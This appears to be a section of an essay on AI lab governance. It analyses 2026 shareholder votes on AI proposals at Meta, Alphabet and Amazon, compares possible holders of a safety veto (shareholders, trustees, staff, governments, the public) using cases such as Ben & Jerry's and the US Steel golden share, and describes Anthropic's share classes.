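A record of votes can make a veto look much weaker than it is. Suppose controllers consider 100 deals, of which 60 would help their companies and 40 would harm them. Knowing that minority shareholders will vote, the controllers drop 30 of the harmful deals and ten of the helpful ones. The minority shareholders then approve 55 of the remaining 60 and reject five harmful ones. The record shows only five rejections, but the veto has stopped 35 harmful deals and ten helpful ones.

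Researchers can't count the dropped deals directly. Restrepo and Subramanian call deterrence "inherently non-observable", and Subramanian (2005) earlier discussed how strict review of mergers could discourage efficient buyouts. Li raises a similar concern about India, where managers might not propose a complex but useful deal if they thought outside shareholders would misunderstand it. The Israeli study avoids part of this problem because existing salaries had to come up for a vote, but it can't include the jobs or raises that controllers never asked for.

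Deterrence could be the main benefit of a safety vote too. But the vote would deter a lab's managers only if they believed shareholders might refuse approval, and shareholders' votes on AI so far give them little reason to believe that.

### Meta's meeting of May 2026

Meta's shareholders voted on ending Mark Zuckerberg's extra votes, and on several AI questions, at the annual meeting on May 27, 2026. All of these shareholder proposals were advisory. The official count in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists about 1,758 million one-vote shares and 342 million ten-vote shares at the meeting, so the ten-vote shares carried 3,423 million of the 5,181 million votes, or 66%. Zuckerberg holds almost all of the ten-vote shares, so no proposal could pass without his support. He has about 61% of all Meta's votes and roughly 13% of the economic interest, according to Railpen's *Pre-declaration*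 (2026), a British pension investor's statement of how it would vote.

*Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter post by a writer who goes by Mr. CorpGov, estimates how everyone else voted. It subtracts Zuckerberg's 3,418.9 million votes from those cast against each shareholder proposal and recalculates the percentages. Meta's official figures give the same results:

| | End the dual-class structure | Report on AI data use |
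| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes for | 1,312.7 million | 503.7 million |
| Votes against | 3,647.7 million | 4,446.9 million |
| Support as counted | 26.5% | 10.2% |
| Votes against, without Zuckerberg's | 228.8 million | 1,028.1 million |
| Support without Zuckerberg's votes | 85.2% | 32.9% |

Shareholders other than Zuckerberg cast 31.1% of the votes for or against ending the dual-class structure, and 85.2% of their votes were in favor. Their support came to 26.5% of the votes for or against, or 25.3% of all votes at the meeting. Multiplying 85.2% by the one-vote shares' 34% of the votes present gives 29%, which is too high because the 34% includes 213 million broker non-votes. These are votes on shares whose owners sent their brokers no instructions, and brokers can cast them only on routine matters, such as appointing the auditor.

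The tally assumes that Zuckerberg cast all his votes as the board recommended. Meta doesn't publish results by share class, but the figures it does publish make this assumption quite safe. His shares were almost certainly represented at the meeting, since the number of ten-vote shares present slightly exceeds his holding. Each of the ten shareholder proposals received fewer than half as many votes in favor as he controls, so he can't have cast all his votes for any of them.

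The tally also counts Meta's other directors and its employees as outsiders, and leaves out abstentions. Including them would lower support for the AI data report only slightly, to 32.5%.

Outside shareholders were willing to oppose Zuckerberg on corporate governance. By the same method, 87.3% supported a yearly advisory vote on executive pay, and 64.7% wanted Meta to publish results by share class. John Elkann, a director who had missed up to 30% of his board and committee meetings, would have received only 44.6%. The result on equal voting seems to have been similar the previous year. The proposal's supporters claimed 88% support from outsiders in 2025 in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an entry in a database for responsible investors.

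Outside shareholders were much less interested in the AI proposals. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative advocacy group, asked for a yearly report on the risks of training AI on improperly obtained data. According to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc* (2026), the board answered that its existing privacy and risk reviews made such a report unnecessary. Another proposal, which asked Meta to assess how it uses people's conversations with its chatbots to personalize advertising and content, received 21.3% of the votes other than Zuckerberg's.

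None of these proposals dealt with dangerous capabilities, model releases or training runs, so they are only indirect evidence about a safety veto. A report costs a company little, while blocking a profitable release could cost shareholders billions, which suggests that a veto would get less support. But a credible warning of mass harm might persuade investors who don't care much about training data.

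### AI proposals at Alphabet and Amazon

Shareholders voted similarly at Alphabet, whose founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin also hold ten-vote shares. Alphabet (2026) advised shareholders to reject every shareholder proposal at its June meeting, and all ten failed. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates the outside vote by removing every ten-vote share and assuming that the holders all followed the board. Amazon has no controlling shareholder, so its official results need no adjustment. The table combines these estimates with the Meta tally and with Amazon's results from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Figures in brackets show official support, and dashes mark proposals for which these sources give no result.

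| Proposal | Meta | Alphabet | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal votes for all shares | 85.2% (26.5%) | 95.9% (31.1%) | – |
| Report on data used to train AI | 32.9% (10.2%) | 37.6% (12.2%) | – |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | – | 28.6% (9.3%) | – |
| Report on meeting climate goals as AI uses more energy | 22.3% (6.9%) | 22.6% (7.3%) | 18.4% |
| Assessment of chatbot data use | 21.3% (6.6%) | – | – |
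| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | – | 11.5% (3.7%) | – |
| Report on water use and AI | – | 4.6% (1.5%) | – |
| Workers' advisory council on AI | – | – | 0.001% |

Alphabet's adjusted figures are probably a little high. They remove all the ten-vote shares, which carry 58.9% of the votes, but Page and Brin hold only 52.7%. If some of the other holders did not vote, or voted against the board, the calculation removes "against" votes that nobody cast. Removing only the founders' votes would give about 79% support for equal voting and 31% for the report on training data. On either method, a large majority of outside shareholders supported equal voting and a minority supported the training-data report.

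The climate proposals are the easiest to compare because shareholders voted on similar ones at all three companies. Support was slightly lower at Amazon than among outside shareholders at Meta and Alphabet, so founder control doesn't explain why these proposals fail. They would have lost by a wide margin even with one vote per share.

Average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The mix of proposals also changed, which may explain part of the fall. Official support for the report on training data hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, going from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet. Support for Amazon's climate proposal fell from 20.1% to 18.4%.

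Some proposals never reached the ballot. In 2025 Amazon asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for permission to leave out 12 shareholder proposals. The SEC's staff agreed on five, the proponents withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. The SEC decided not to review such requests in the 2026 season, and all seven proposals Amazon wanted to leave out stayed off the ballot. An approval right in the charter would avoid this problem, because the company itself would have to put the question to its shareholders.

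### Why outsiders vote this way

A few asset managers have a large influence on these results. According to Boardroom Alpha, the large index fund managers Vanguard, BlackRock, State Street and Geode together hold about 433 million Meta shares. That equals 28% of the votes that shareholders other than Zuckerberg cast on the AI data report. If all four opposed it, their votes would have raised outside support from 33% to 61%.

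The count doesn't show how the four managers voted on the AI report, but it gives some indication of how they voted on equal voting. Only 237 million votes other than Zuckerberg's were against that proposal or abstained. If the four managers voted all their shares, at least 45% of their votes must have supported it, and probably many more. Large index managers generally have policies favoring one vote per share. They tend to judge requests for reports case by case, based on whether the issue threatens the company's finances and whether the company already deals with it.

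This approach saves money. An index fund holds shares in hundreds or thousands of companies and charges very low fees, so its manager can't spend much time on each ballot. Glass Lewis counted more than 175 shareholder proposals in five years at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta alone. A manager can apply a policy of equal votes without studying Meta, but would have to do research to judge whether Meta obtains its training data properly.

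Many investors therefore buy advice from proxy advisers, firms that analyze ballots and recommend how to vote. Glass Lewis, one of the largest, says investors are reluctant to override a board unless the proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. This explanation is plausible, but Glass Lewis seems to infer it from voting patterns rather than by asking investors.

The wording of a proposal can also put off investors who share its concerns. The proposal to give Alphabet's audit committee formal responsibility for AI received an estimated 11.5% of the outside vote. Glass Lewis suggests that some investors thought audit committees were already overstretched. Alphabet also cited the separate risk and compliance committee it had created in October 2025 as a reason to vote no. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal with prompting the company to create that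 committee, but gives no evidence beyond the timing.

Railpen said it supported publishing Meta's voting results by share class partly because Meta would need to do little extra analysis. A safety proposal would probably do best if it were equally simple and familiar. Many investors might support a charter amendment giving them a vote on changes to the safety framework because it would increase their rights, but they might then approve every change the board proposed. The 85% support for equal voting at Meta shows that outsiders want more power, but the 33% support for the AI report suggests that most wouldn't use that power to press the company on AI.

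A higher threshold would give a cautious minority more influence. If a release needed two-thirds of the outside votes, just over a third could block it. The estimated 37.6% who wanted Alphabet's report on training data would have been enough, and the 32.9% at Meta would have fallen just short. But some investors who want a report would still approve a profitable release.

### Investors who own the whole market

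Investors who voted based on the total effect on their portfolios should be more cautious than these results suggest. In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), the legal scholar Madison Condon argued that large diversified investors have a financial reason to make individual companies cut their emissions, even at some cost to those companies, because climate damage reduces the value of their other holdings. James McRitchie's lawsuit against Meta relied on similar reasoning.

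In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that many shareholders would give up some profit to avoid doing harm, and that companies should let them vote on such choices. They thought this mattered most where a company can prevent a harm more cheaply than its shareholders can repair it afterwards. A catastrophic AI release would be such a case, because no charitable donation could undo the harm.

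The climate proposals are a reasonable test of Condon's argument. Emissions affect the whole economy, and the proposals were only for a report, yet they won just 18% to 23% of outside votes. If concern for the wider portfolio were a strong motive, they should have won more, even though a report doesn't cut emissions and the big managers may prefer to press companies in private.

The managers' own incentives help explain the result. In the earlier example, a fund would gain $90 million from a dangerous release but expect to lose $120 million on its other holdings, so blocking the release would save its investors $30 million on average. A manager that charges 0.05% a year would earn only $15,000 more in annual fees, which might not pay for the research needed to decide how to vote.

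This matters less for Hart and Zingales' argument, which is about what the ultimate owners want. Asset managers vote their shares in Meta and Alphabet for savers they seldom consult. Some of those savers might accept lower returns in exchange for safer AI, but the official counts record only the managers' choices.

Competition between labs makes the portfolio argument harder to apply. Blocking a release at one company won't protect a fund's other holdings if a rival releases an equally dangerous model a month later. A fund that owned shares in every listed developer could vote for the same safeguards at all of them, but not at OpenAI, which is still private. At the founder-controlled companies, its vote would have little effect unless the charter excluded the founders' shares from the count.

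## Who could legitimately hold a veto over safety

Outside shareholders are convenient holders of a safety veto because they already have votes, but a lab's charter could give the veto to almost anybody, including trustees, staff, a government department or a panel of users. A good choice is someone whose refusal is legitimate, meaning that the people it binds have reason to accept it even when they think it is wrong.

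### Five tests

A veto holder should be exposed to the harm or represent people who are. Only the people who would bear a risk can consent to it, and they have good reason to examine it closely. Nobody could meet this test literally, since a catastrophic release might hurt billions of people and no lab could ask them all. Exposure to the harm alone also isn't ideal, because the same people would lose something if a lab withheld a model that could help find new medicines, and someone blamed for accidents but never for delays will refuse too often.

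The veto holder should be independent of the founder. A founder who can appoint, pay or dismiss the holder is in effect approving their own decisions, which is why Delaware's judges examined the M&F committee members' business ties. Independence isn't enough by itself, because a rival lab would also be independent but would have strong reasons to refuse approval.

Competence matters because a refusal does good only if it stops a harmful release. In the earlier example, 10 of every 100 flagged releases would do serious harm. A holder who refused one in five at random would stop, on average, two harmful releases and 18 harmless ones. Holders can rely on experts to run the tests, as a judge relies on expert witnesses, but they must be able to recognize a bad answer.

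Someone must also be able to correct a veto holder who uses the power badly. This makes the holder less independent, because anyone who can dismiss them can put pressure on them. Court systems handle this conflict by giving judges secure jobs but requiring them to publish reasons for their decisions, and by letting higher courts overturn those decisions. Members of a safety panel could similarly serve long fixed terms, give written reasons and be removed by a court for misconduct.

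Finally, the people bound by the veto should have accepted it in advance. Investors who buy shares under a charter that contains a veto know about it and can pay less for them. A founder who signed the charter can hardly claim to be surprised when the veto is used. A statute binds companies that never agreed to it, but its authority comes from an elected legislature. In both cases the veto's scope needs to be clear, because a founder who accepts a veto over dangerous releases hasn't accepted one over the company's politics.

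### The case for leaving the decision with founders

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), by the legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, makes the best-known defense of founder control. Founders often believe in plans whose value they can't prove to others. Suppose a founder thinks a product will be worth $10 billion after six years of losses, while investors expect it to fail and would stop after two. With control, the founder can continue. If the founder is right, the investors also gain, because they share the profits in proportion to their holdings.

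Goshen and Hamdani see control as more than a way to take money from minority shareholders. They would have courts police self-dealing and leave business strategy to the founder. A veto over releases would take away the kind of decision the founder kept control to make.

The argument for founder control can also be made on safety grounds. Suppose a founder wants to hold back a profitable model for six months because a test result is worrying but hard to interpret. At a company with no controlling shareholder, impatient investors could replace the founder with someone who would release it. A founder with most of the votes could delay the release without that risk.

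A lab could protect a cautious founder from its investors and still require outside approval for dangerous steps, because the founder would need consent to go ahead with a release but not to delay one. The charter would have to limit the approval right to decisions that increase risk. Otherwise, the holder could block a stricter safety framework. Even with that limit, the holder might withhold approval to extract concessions from the founder.

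The safety argument also assumes that the founder is cautious and will stay that way. High-vote shares protect a reckless founder just as well, and they can outlast the founder. Shill (2023), in *The Social Costs (and Benefits) of Dual-Class Stock*, notes that Henry Ford's descendants own about 2% of Ford's equity but control 40% of the votes.

Shill mainly objects that research on dual-class shares has concentrated on the harm to investors, when some of the most important harms fall on other people. When minority shareholders sued to stop Henry Ford from building his huge River Rouge factory, he owned most of the company, so he could outvote them but would also have borne most of the loss if the factory had failed. The founders of Snap, by contrast, control 99% of its votes with about 9% of its equity. Shill argues that founders in this position can use a large company's resources for personal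 as well as business ends, and he connects their power to concerns about privacy, misinformation and pollution.

Goshen and Hamdani give investors a reason to tolerate a belief the founder can't prove, because the investors chose to back it and will share in any success. That reason doesn't apply to someone who owns no stock and might be hurt by the result.

Shill accepts that dual-class shares can have social benefits as well as costs, and he doesn't think giving investors more say would be enough to deal with the costs. One of his remedies uses government contracts. The climate proposal at Amazon failed even though the company has no controlling shareholder, which supports his doubts about investors. Founders may therefore be no worse for the public than scattered investors. But founders still shouldn't have the only say, because neither they nor investors bear most of the risk.

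### Mission trustees and the Ben & Jerry's experiment

A lab could instead give the veto to trustees who don't profit from its releases. The most detailed criticism of this idea is *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), in which Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard warn about people whom investors can't restrain. Fried also worked on the study of Israeli pay votes, which found that outside investors can restrain a controller.

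Fried and Reiter use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors, answer only to themselves, and can override investors to decide how much profit a company should give up for its mission. They call guardians "fully insulated" if investors can't remove them, and "partly insulated" if a large majority of investors can.

They found only three companies where guardians had a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They left out Patagonia, Bosch and Mozilla, which have missions but no outside investors. They also left out the chocolate maker Hershey, which a charitable trust controls, and the drug company Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls. The trust and the foundation both need company profits to pay for their good works, so they want much the same thing as the other shareholders.

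Critics of guardians usually expect them to do too little, because founders, investors and staff with equity will all press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter agree that this could happen but argue that guardians may also do too much, with Ben & Jerry's as their main example.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream company, in Vermont in 1978. They took it public in 1984 and kept control through dual-class shares. By 1999 the stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 Unilever bought the company. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to fill only two of the board's 11 seats. The other nine directors would choose their own successors, and nobody could remove one of them unless a majority of the nine asked for it.

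Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations. The board was primarily responsible for the social mission and the brand's integrity. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways it reasonably considered inconsistent with that integrity.

For two decades, the Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. In July 2020, the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements beyond the country's 1967 borders. Israeli law barred the local licensee, Avi Zinger, from refusing to sell in the settlements while selling in Israel. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his license when it expired at the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added that the brand would stay in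 Israel under a different arrangement. The board told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position.

The dispute then went on for more than four years:

- **July 2021:** Unilever's shares fell by as much as 6%, a loss of almost $10 billion in market value and far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. At least six US states later told their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of its stock.
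- **June 2022:** Unilever settled a lawsuit by Zinger. It gave him everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the settlements permanently, including the Hebrew trademarks.
- **July to December 2022:** The board sued Unilever over the transfer, and they settled. Unilever promised $5 million for human-rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with its consent. It also promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers.
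- **November 2024:** The board sued again, saying that Unilever had broken the settlement. Unilever denied it. The following June it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, because it said the trustees were resisting an audit.
- **December 2025:** Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. A new nine-year term limit disqualified Mittal and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By early 2026 only the two company appointees were left, and the former directors were challenging the changes in court.

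Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission as they understood it. They had wanted the ice cream out of Israel, but Zinger, whose license was going to expire, ended up owning the business. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, when the non-profit's directors dismissed Sam Altman but soon had to take him back.

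They prefer Anthropic's arrangement, in which a large enough majority of investors can end the trust. They call this a "kill switch" and admit that it makes the trustees more likely to do too little. They don't expect investors to use it when humanity is really at risk, because few would oppose the trustees then, and those few would fear public criticism or government intervention. That seems optimistic, because people will probably disagree about how dangerous a model is until after its release, and investors who stand to make billions from it will find it easy to believe that the trustees are being unreasonable.

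### How much the Ben & Jerry's case proves

Both companies with fully insulated guardians had a public crisis. If each arrangement had a one-in-four chance of failing, both would fail about 6% of the time, so a low failure rate looks unlikely. But two cases are too few to tell whether the chance is closer to 40% or 90%. The arrangements lasted about 25 years in total before breaking down, 21 of them at Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused either crisis, but they have no comparison group to test this, and they don't claim that guardians always fail.

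Some of the losses also had other causes. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that Unilever published disappointing results at about the time of the announcement, and the headline of the article they cite for the fall in its share price attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, said in September 2022 that he would retire, but the Reuters headline they cite links this to the "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy part of a drug company. The lawsuits and the states' divestments are much easier to trace to the board. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

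Another explanation for the second half of the double trouble is that the guardians had too little power. They could object to a trademark license, but Unilever controlled the assets, the staff and even the website. When they objected, Unilever gave Zinger the business. They might have stopped the transfer if they had held a firm right to approve such deals and had gone to court in time.

A stronger right, though, would have made the conflict even more expensive for Unilever. Fried and Reiter also argue that the board was acting outside its mandate, because the company's mission had historically concerned matters such as sustainable farming and growth hormones in milk. An AI lab could avoid much of that dispute by giving trustees firm powers over a short list of decisions. It is easier to agree on whether a model has crossed a numerical danger threshold than on what a "social mission" requires.

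Fried and Reiter's standard partly assumes that guardians should answer to investors. They define accountability as the investors' power to replace the guardians and call guardians "agents without principals". But they also say the arrangement might have worked as intended if guardians had cost investors money while advancing the mission. In a footnote, they leave open whether society is better off with fully insulated guardians at OpenAI. Their evidence therefore supports making guardians answer to someone, but not necessarily to investors, who would profit from a risky release. A court or a public official could have the power to remove guardians instead.

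### Shareholders and employees

Outside shareholders do best on the mandate test, because company law already gives them votes and a charter can easily add a vote on safety decisions. They are independent of the founder if the company counts only disinterested votes. They are much weaker on exposure, competence and accountability because of their voting record and their stake in the profits.

Employees know much more than outsiders about what happens inside a lab. Safety staff might see a dangerous test result within hours and would know if managers had started using an untested model internally. They would also be exposed to an accident, like everyone else. However, the company pays them, can dismiss them, and often gives them stock that gains value when a release succeeds.

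Staff can have great influence without any formal right. In 2023, after OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, at least partly for safety reasons, 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Some of them may have thought only that the directors had handled the firing badly, but the episode gives reason to doubt that employees would stand up to a popular founder.

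Denmark gives employees a smaller role. At Novo Nordisk, they can elect one director for every two that shareholders elect. A lab could copy this, or let safety staff refer a decision to an outside panel by secret ballot. The panel would then benefit from what the staff know, but the decision would not depend on people who could lose their jobs or stock gains by refusing approval.

### Governments and the US Steel golden share

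Trustees at one lab can't do much about its competitors. Fried and Reiter expect labs without such trustees to rush into any profitable business that a lab with them gives up. A government could require approval at every lab in its territory, and it represents people who would suffer from an accident, though only those in its own country.

The United States already has a veto of this kind at one company. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025 for nearly $15 billion, the White House made a "golden share" a condition of its approval, as Paoli (2025) reports. The law firm Cravath, drawing on press accounts, describes it as a single share that nobody can sell or transfer and that carries no economic benefit. According to Fortune (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that US Steel would need the president's consent to:

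- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh
- change its name
- move production or jobs out of the country
- close factories
- reincorporate abroad.

US Steel's summary, quoted in Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, also lists cuts to Nippon's promised investment among the actions that need government consent, and says the government can appoint one independent director. (CFIUS is the federal committee that reviews foreign investments.) The consent requirement is in the company's charter, and the passage quoted in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* also forbids the company to do the same things indirectly, for example through a merger.

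The government first used the share as a threat. In September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois. WTTW's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025) reports that Lutnick told the company Trump would use his golden-share power. US Steel reversed its decision, apparently without the need for a formal refusal. Transport Topics (2025) quotes the White House as saying it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority".

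The protection may not last long. Value the Markets' *US Steel to end steel production at Illinois plant but no layoffs* reports that it runs until 2035 for most US Steel plants but only until 2027 for Granite City.

The share does well on the mandate test because Nippon accepted it before completing the purchase, though under heavy pressure. Its accountability is more doubtful. Spotlight PA (2025) found that the filings require the consent of Donald J. Trump by name while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The White House answered that the power belongs to whoever is president, but the filings don't provide for that. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation Senior Vice President*, Trump (2025) wrote that he holds the share. He delegated its consent powers to a Commerce Department official and appointed a lawyer from that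 department as the director. Such a director can hardly be independent of the president, even if independent of Nippon.

Voters can remove a president, but they judge a whole term, and few would choose a candidate because of one decision about a steel plant. They would also struggle to check how a president uses the share because, as Weil notes, the security agreement behind it is not public.

A golden share in an AI lab could go wrong in similar ways. An official might approve a dangerous model because the armed forces wanted it, or threaten to block a safe one unless the lab made it more flattering toward the government. The golden share would also be harder to enforce, because everyone in Granite City would notice if the plant stopped working, while a lab can start using a model internally without any outward sign.

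A government veto would be more legitimate if a legislature created it for all labs, set the danger threshold in advance, and gave the decision to a technical agency that had to publish its reasons. A court could then check whether the agency had followed the law. The agency might still lack the staff to keep up with the labs.

### The public and Meta's Oversight Board

Asking the people at risk directly would satisfy the exposure test, and Facebook once tried something similar. From 2009 it let users vote on policy changes, and the result was binding if at least 30% of them took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, nearly nine in ten voters opposed the proposed changes, which included ending the votes. Only about 670,000 of roughly a billion users had voted, far below 30%, so Facebook made the changes anyway.

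Facebook, now called Meta, later tried having representatives review its decisions about individual posts. In 2020 it set up the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, to do this. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped choose the other members, and it pays for the board through a separate trust. Users can appeal to the board, but they don't elect it.

Meta must follow the Oversight Board's decisions on whether a post stays up or comes down, unless doing so would break the law. The board's policy recommendations are only advisory. In 2023 the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened his opponents with violence, and it recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

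In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first putting the changes to its Oversight Board. The board initially welcomed a rethink of fact-checking. In April it criticized Meta for acting hastily and outside its normal procedure, and asked the company to assess the effects on human rights. The board could still overturn Meta's decisions about particular posts, but it had no power to restore the old rules.

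A safety panel with the same powers could block one model, but the lab could then raise the danger threshold before the next one, so the panel would also need a veto over changes to the safety framework.

A lab or a legislature could also choose members of the public at random, as courts choose jurors, and give them expert advisers. The members would be exposed to the harm and independent of the founder. They would need time to learn the subject, so they would be better at deciding how much risk a framework should allow than at judging a release due in four days. After the panel disbanded, they would not answer to anyone for the result.

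### Comparing the possible holders

A lab can make up for a lack of expertise by paying evaluators to advise trustees or a citizens' panel, and it can create a mandate by amending its charter, but it can't make investors bear other people's injuries or make its own employees fully independent of it. Trustees or a public body are therefore better candidates than shareholders or staff, provided that someone other than the controller can remove trustees who misuse their power. Shareholders could still usefully hold a second veto over changes to the trustees' powers, because such changes are rare and take less technical knowledge to judge than a release does.

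The table assumes that the charter or a statute defines the veto clearly and that the company doesn't count the controller's votes.

| Holder | Exposure to the harm | Independence from the controller | Competence | Accountability | Mandate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside shareholders | Mostly financial, and they profit from releases | Good, if suppliers and other interested investors can't vote | Low | Weak, since fund managers seldom consult savers | Strong, through the charter |
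| Mission trustees | Only as members of the public | Good, if the controller can't appoint, pay or remove them | Depends on the trustees and their advisers | Weak, if they choose their own successors | Strong for a short list of decisions, weak for a vague mission |
| Employees | Direct, but many own stock | Weak | High | Weak towards outsiders | Possible through the charter |
| Governments | Through their own citizens only | Usually good, but other political aims can interfere | Varies | Elections and courts | Strong, if a legislature grants the power |
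| Users or the public | Direct | Good, if the company doesn't choose the representatives | Low without expert help | Weak for a random panel, better for elected representatives | None yet at AI labs, so a charter or statute would have to create it |

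## Choosing the directors: Anthropic's trust, founder share and employee shares

Anthropic already has mission trustees, who choose directors but don't approve decisions. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors, while the seven co-founders together control the outcome of nearly all other shareholder votes. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, so the company is now a public test of whether the right to appoint directors can restrain founders who hold most of the votes.

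### Five classes of stock

The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock, one of which the public can buy.

| Class | Main holders | General shareholder votes | Special power | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
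| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1%, on a single share | None | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on "certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Business partners, such as Alphabet and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | None | Yes |

The structure has some precedents. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares it with that of the New York Times, where a family trust's shares elect most of the directors. Anthropic's structure is unusual because one group elects most of the board and a different group wins the general votes.

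Investors in the offering have little voting power. They bought 1,127 million Class A shares, including 147 million that the banks running the sale had an option to buy, according to Anthropic (2026). The founders' holdings, as listed by Financial Express, imply a total of about 7.5 billion Class A shares, so the new investors have about 15% of Class A and 7.5% of the general vote.

Alphabet and Amazon own much more of the company but have no general votes. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that Alphabet holds 1.79 billion Class N shares and Amazon 1.92 billion, together about two-thirds of the class. If either sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes. That would dilute the voting power of the other Class A holders but not that of the founders' special share.

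### How the founder share works

The number of votes carried by the founders' Class F share varies with the votes of the other shares. If all the other shares voting on a general matter carry *V* votes, the Class F share carries (0.501 / 0.499) × *V*, or about 1.004*V*. With 7.5 billion Class A votes, that is about 7.53 billion. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain about a billion votes.

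The founders' special votes also don't depend on how much stock they own, according to the prospectus warnings relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The founders own about 10% of the company between them, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and could apparently sell or give away all of it and keep 50.1% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, needed at least 12.8% of Facebook's equity to keep his majority. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the company's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Ordinary high-vote shares would have tied their control to stock they intend to give away.

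Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides how to cast the Class F share. Protos points out that any four of the seven can therefore decide how it is voted. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can't do so alone. The founders can also vote their own Class A shares however they like. Those shares add about 11% of the general vote, bringing the founders' total to about 61% when all seven agree.

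If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F vote generally follows the split among Class A holders, provided enough of them vote, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. If 60% of the Class A votes cast favor a proposal, the Class F vote also splits 60 to 40, and the overall result is still 60%. The decision therefore rests with Class A holders, including the founders, who own about 22% of that class.

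Such deadlocks should be rare, because seven people who all vote on a yes-or-no question can't split evenly. A deadlock requires an abstention, a departure, or a decision for which Founder LLC needs more than a simple majority. The rule lets ordinary shareholders break a deadlock among the founders, but it doesn't help them overrule founders who agree.

The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) notes that the Class F share has no expiry date. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it. The founders' control would normally last about 18 months after the group fell below three. While exactly three remained, two of them could presumably direct more than half of the company's general votes. The arrangement can also end if Founder LLC is dissolved.

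Class A holders would then decide general questions and elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. Reuters reports that the board would be divided into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors' terms would end each year. If enough founders left, the trust would still only choose directors, and ordinary shareholders would gain the votes that the founders had lost. The prediction by thezvi that the trust "will run Anthropic" at that point therefore goes too far.

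### How the founders got their share

The Legal 500 column found no founder share in the first of Anthropic's seven draft registration documents. Under that draft, the trust would have elected most of the board, and holders of ordinary voting stock would have decided everything else. A later draft added the founder share, which gave the founders control of those remaining votes.

Creating a new class of common stock requires a charter amendment, so the existing shareholders had to approve it. Anthropic had already amended its charter in September 2026 to prepare for the listing. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) expected another amendment to add the founders' special votes just before the offering closed. The prospectus does schedule the issue of the Class F share for that time.

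Delaware law didn't require a separate vote by shareholders with no tie to the founders, and it is unclear whether Anthropic held one. Such a vote would have been good evidence of consent, because the founders were receiving something the other shareholders were not. But the company had little legal reason to hold one. Before the offering, the founders owned about 26% of Class A, less than the one-third SB 21 requires for shareholders without a majority to count as controllers. Disinterested directors could probably have protected the change in court by approving it, and four of the six directors sitting in early October were not founders.

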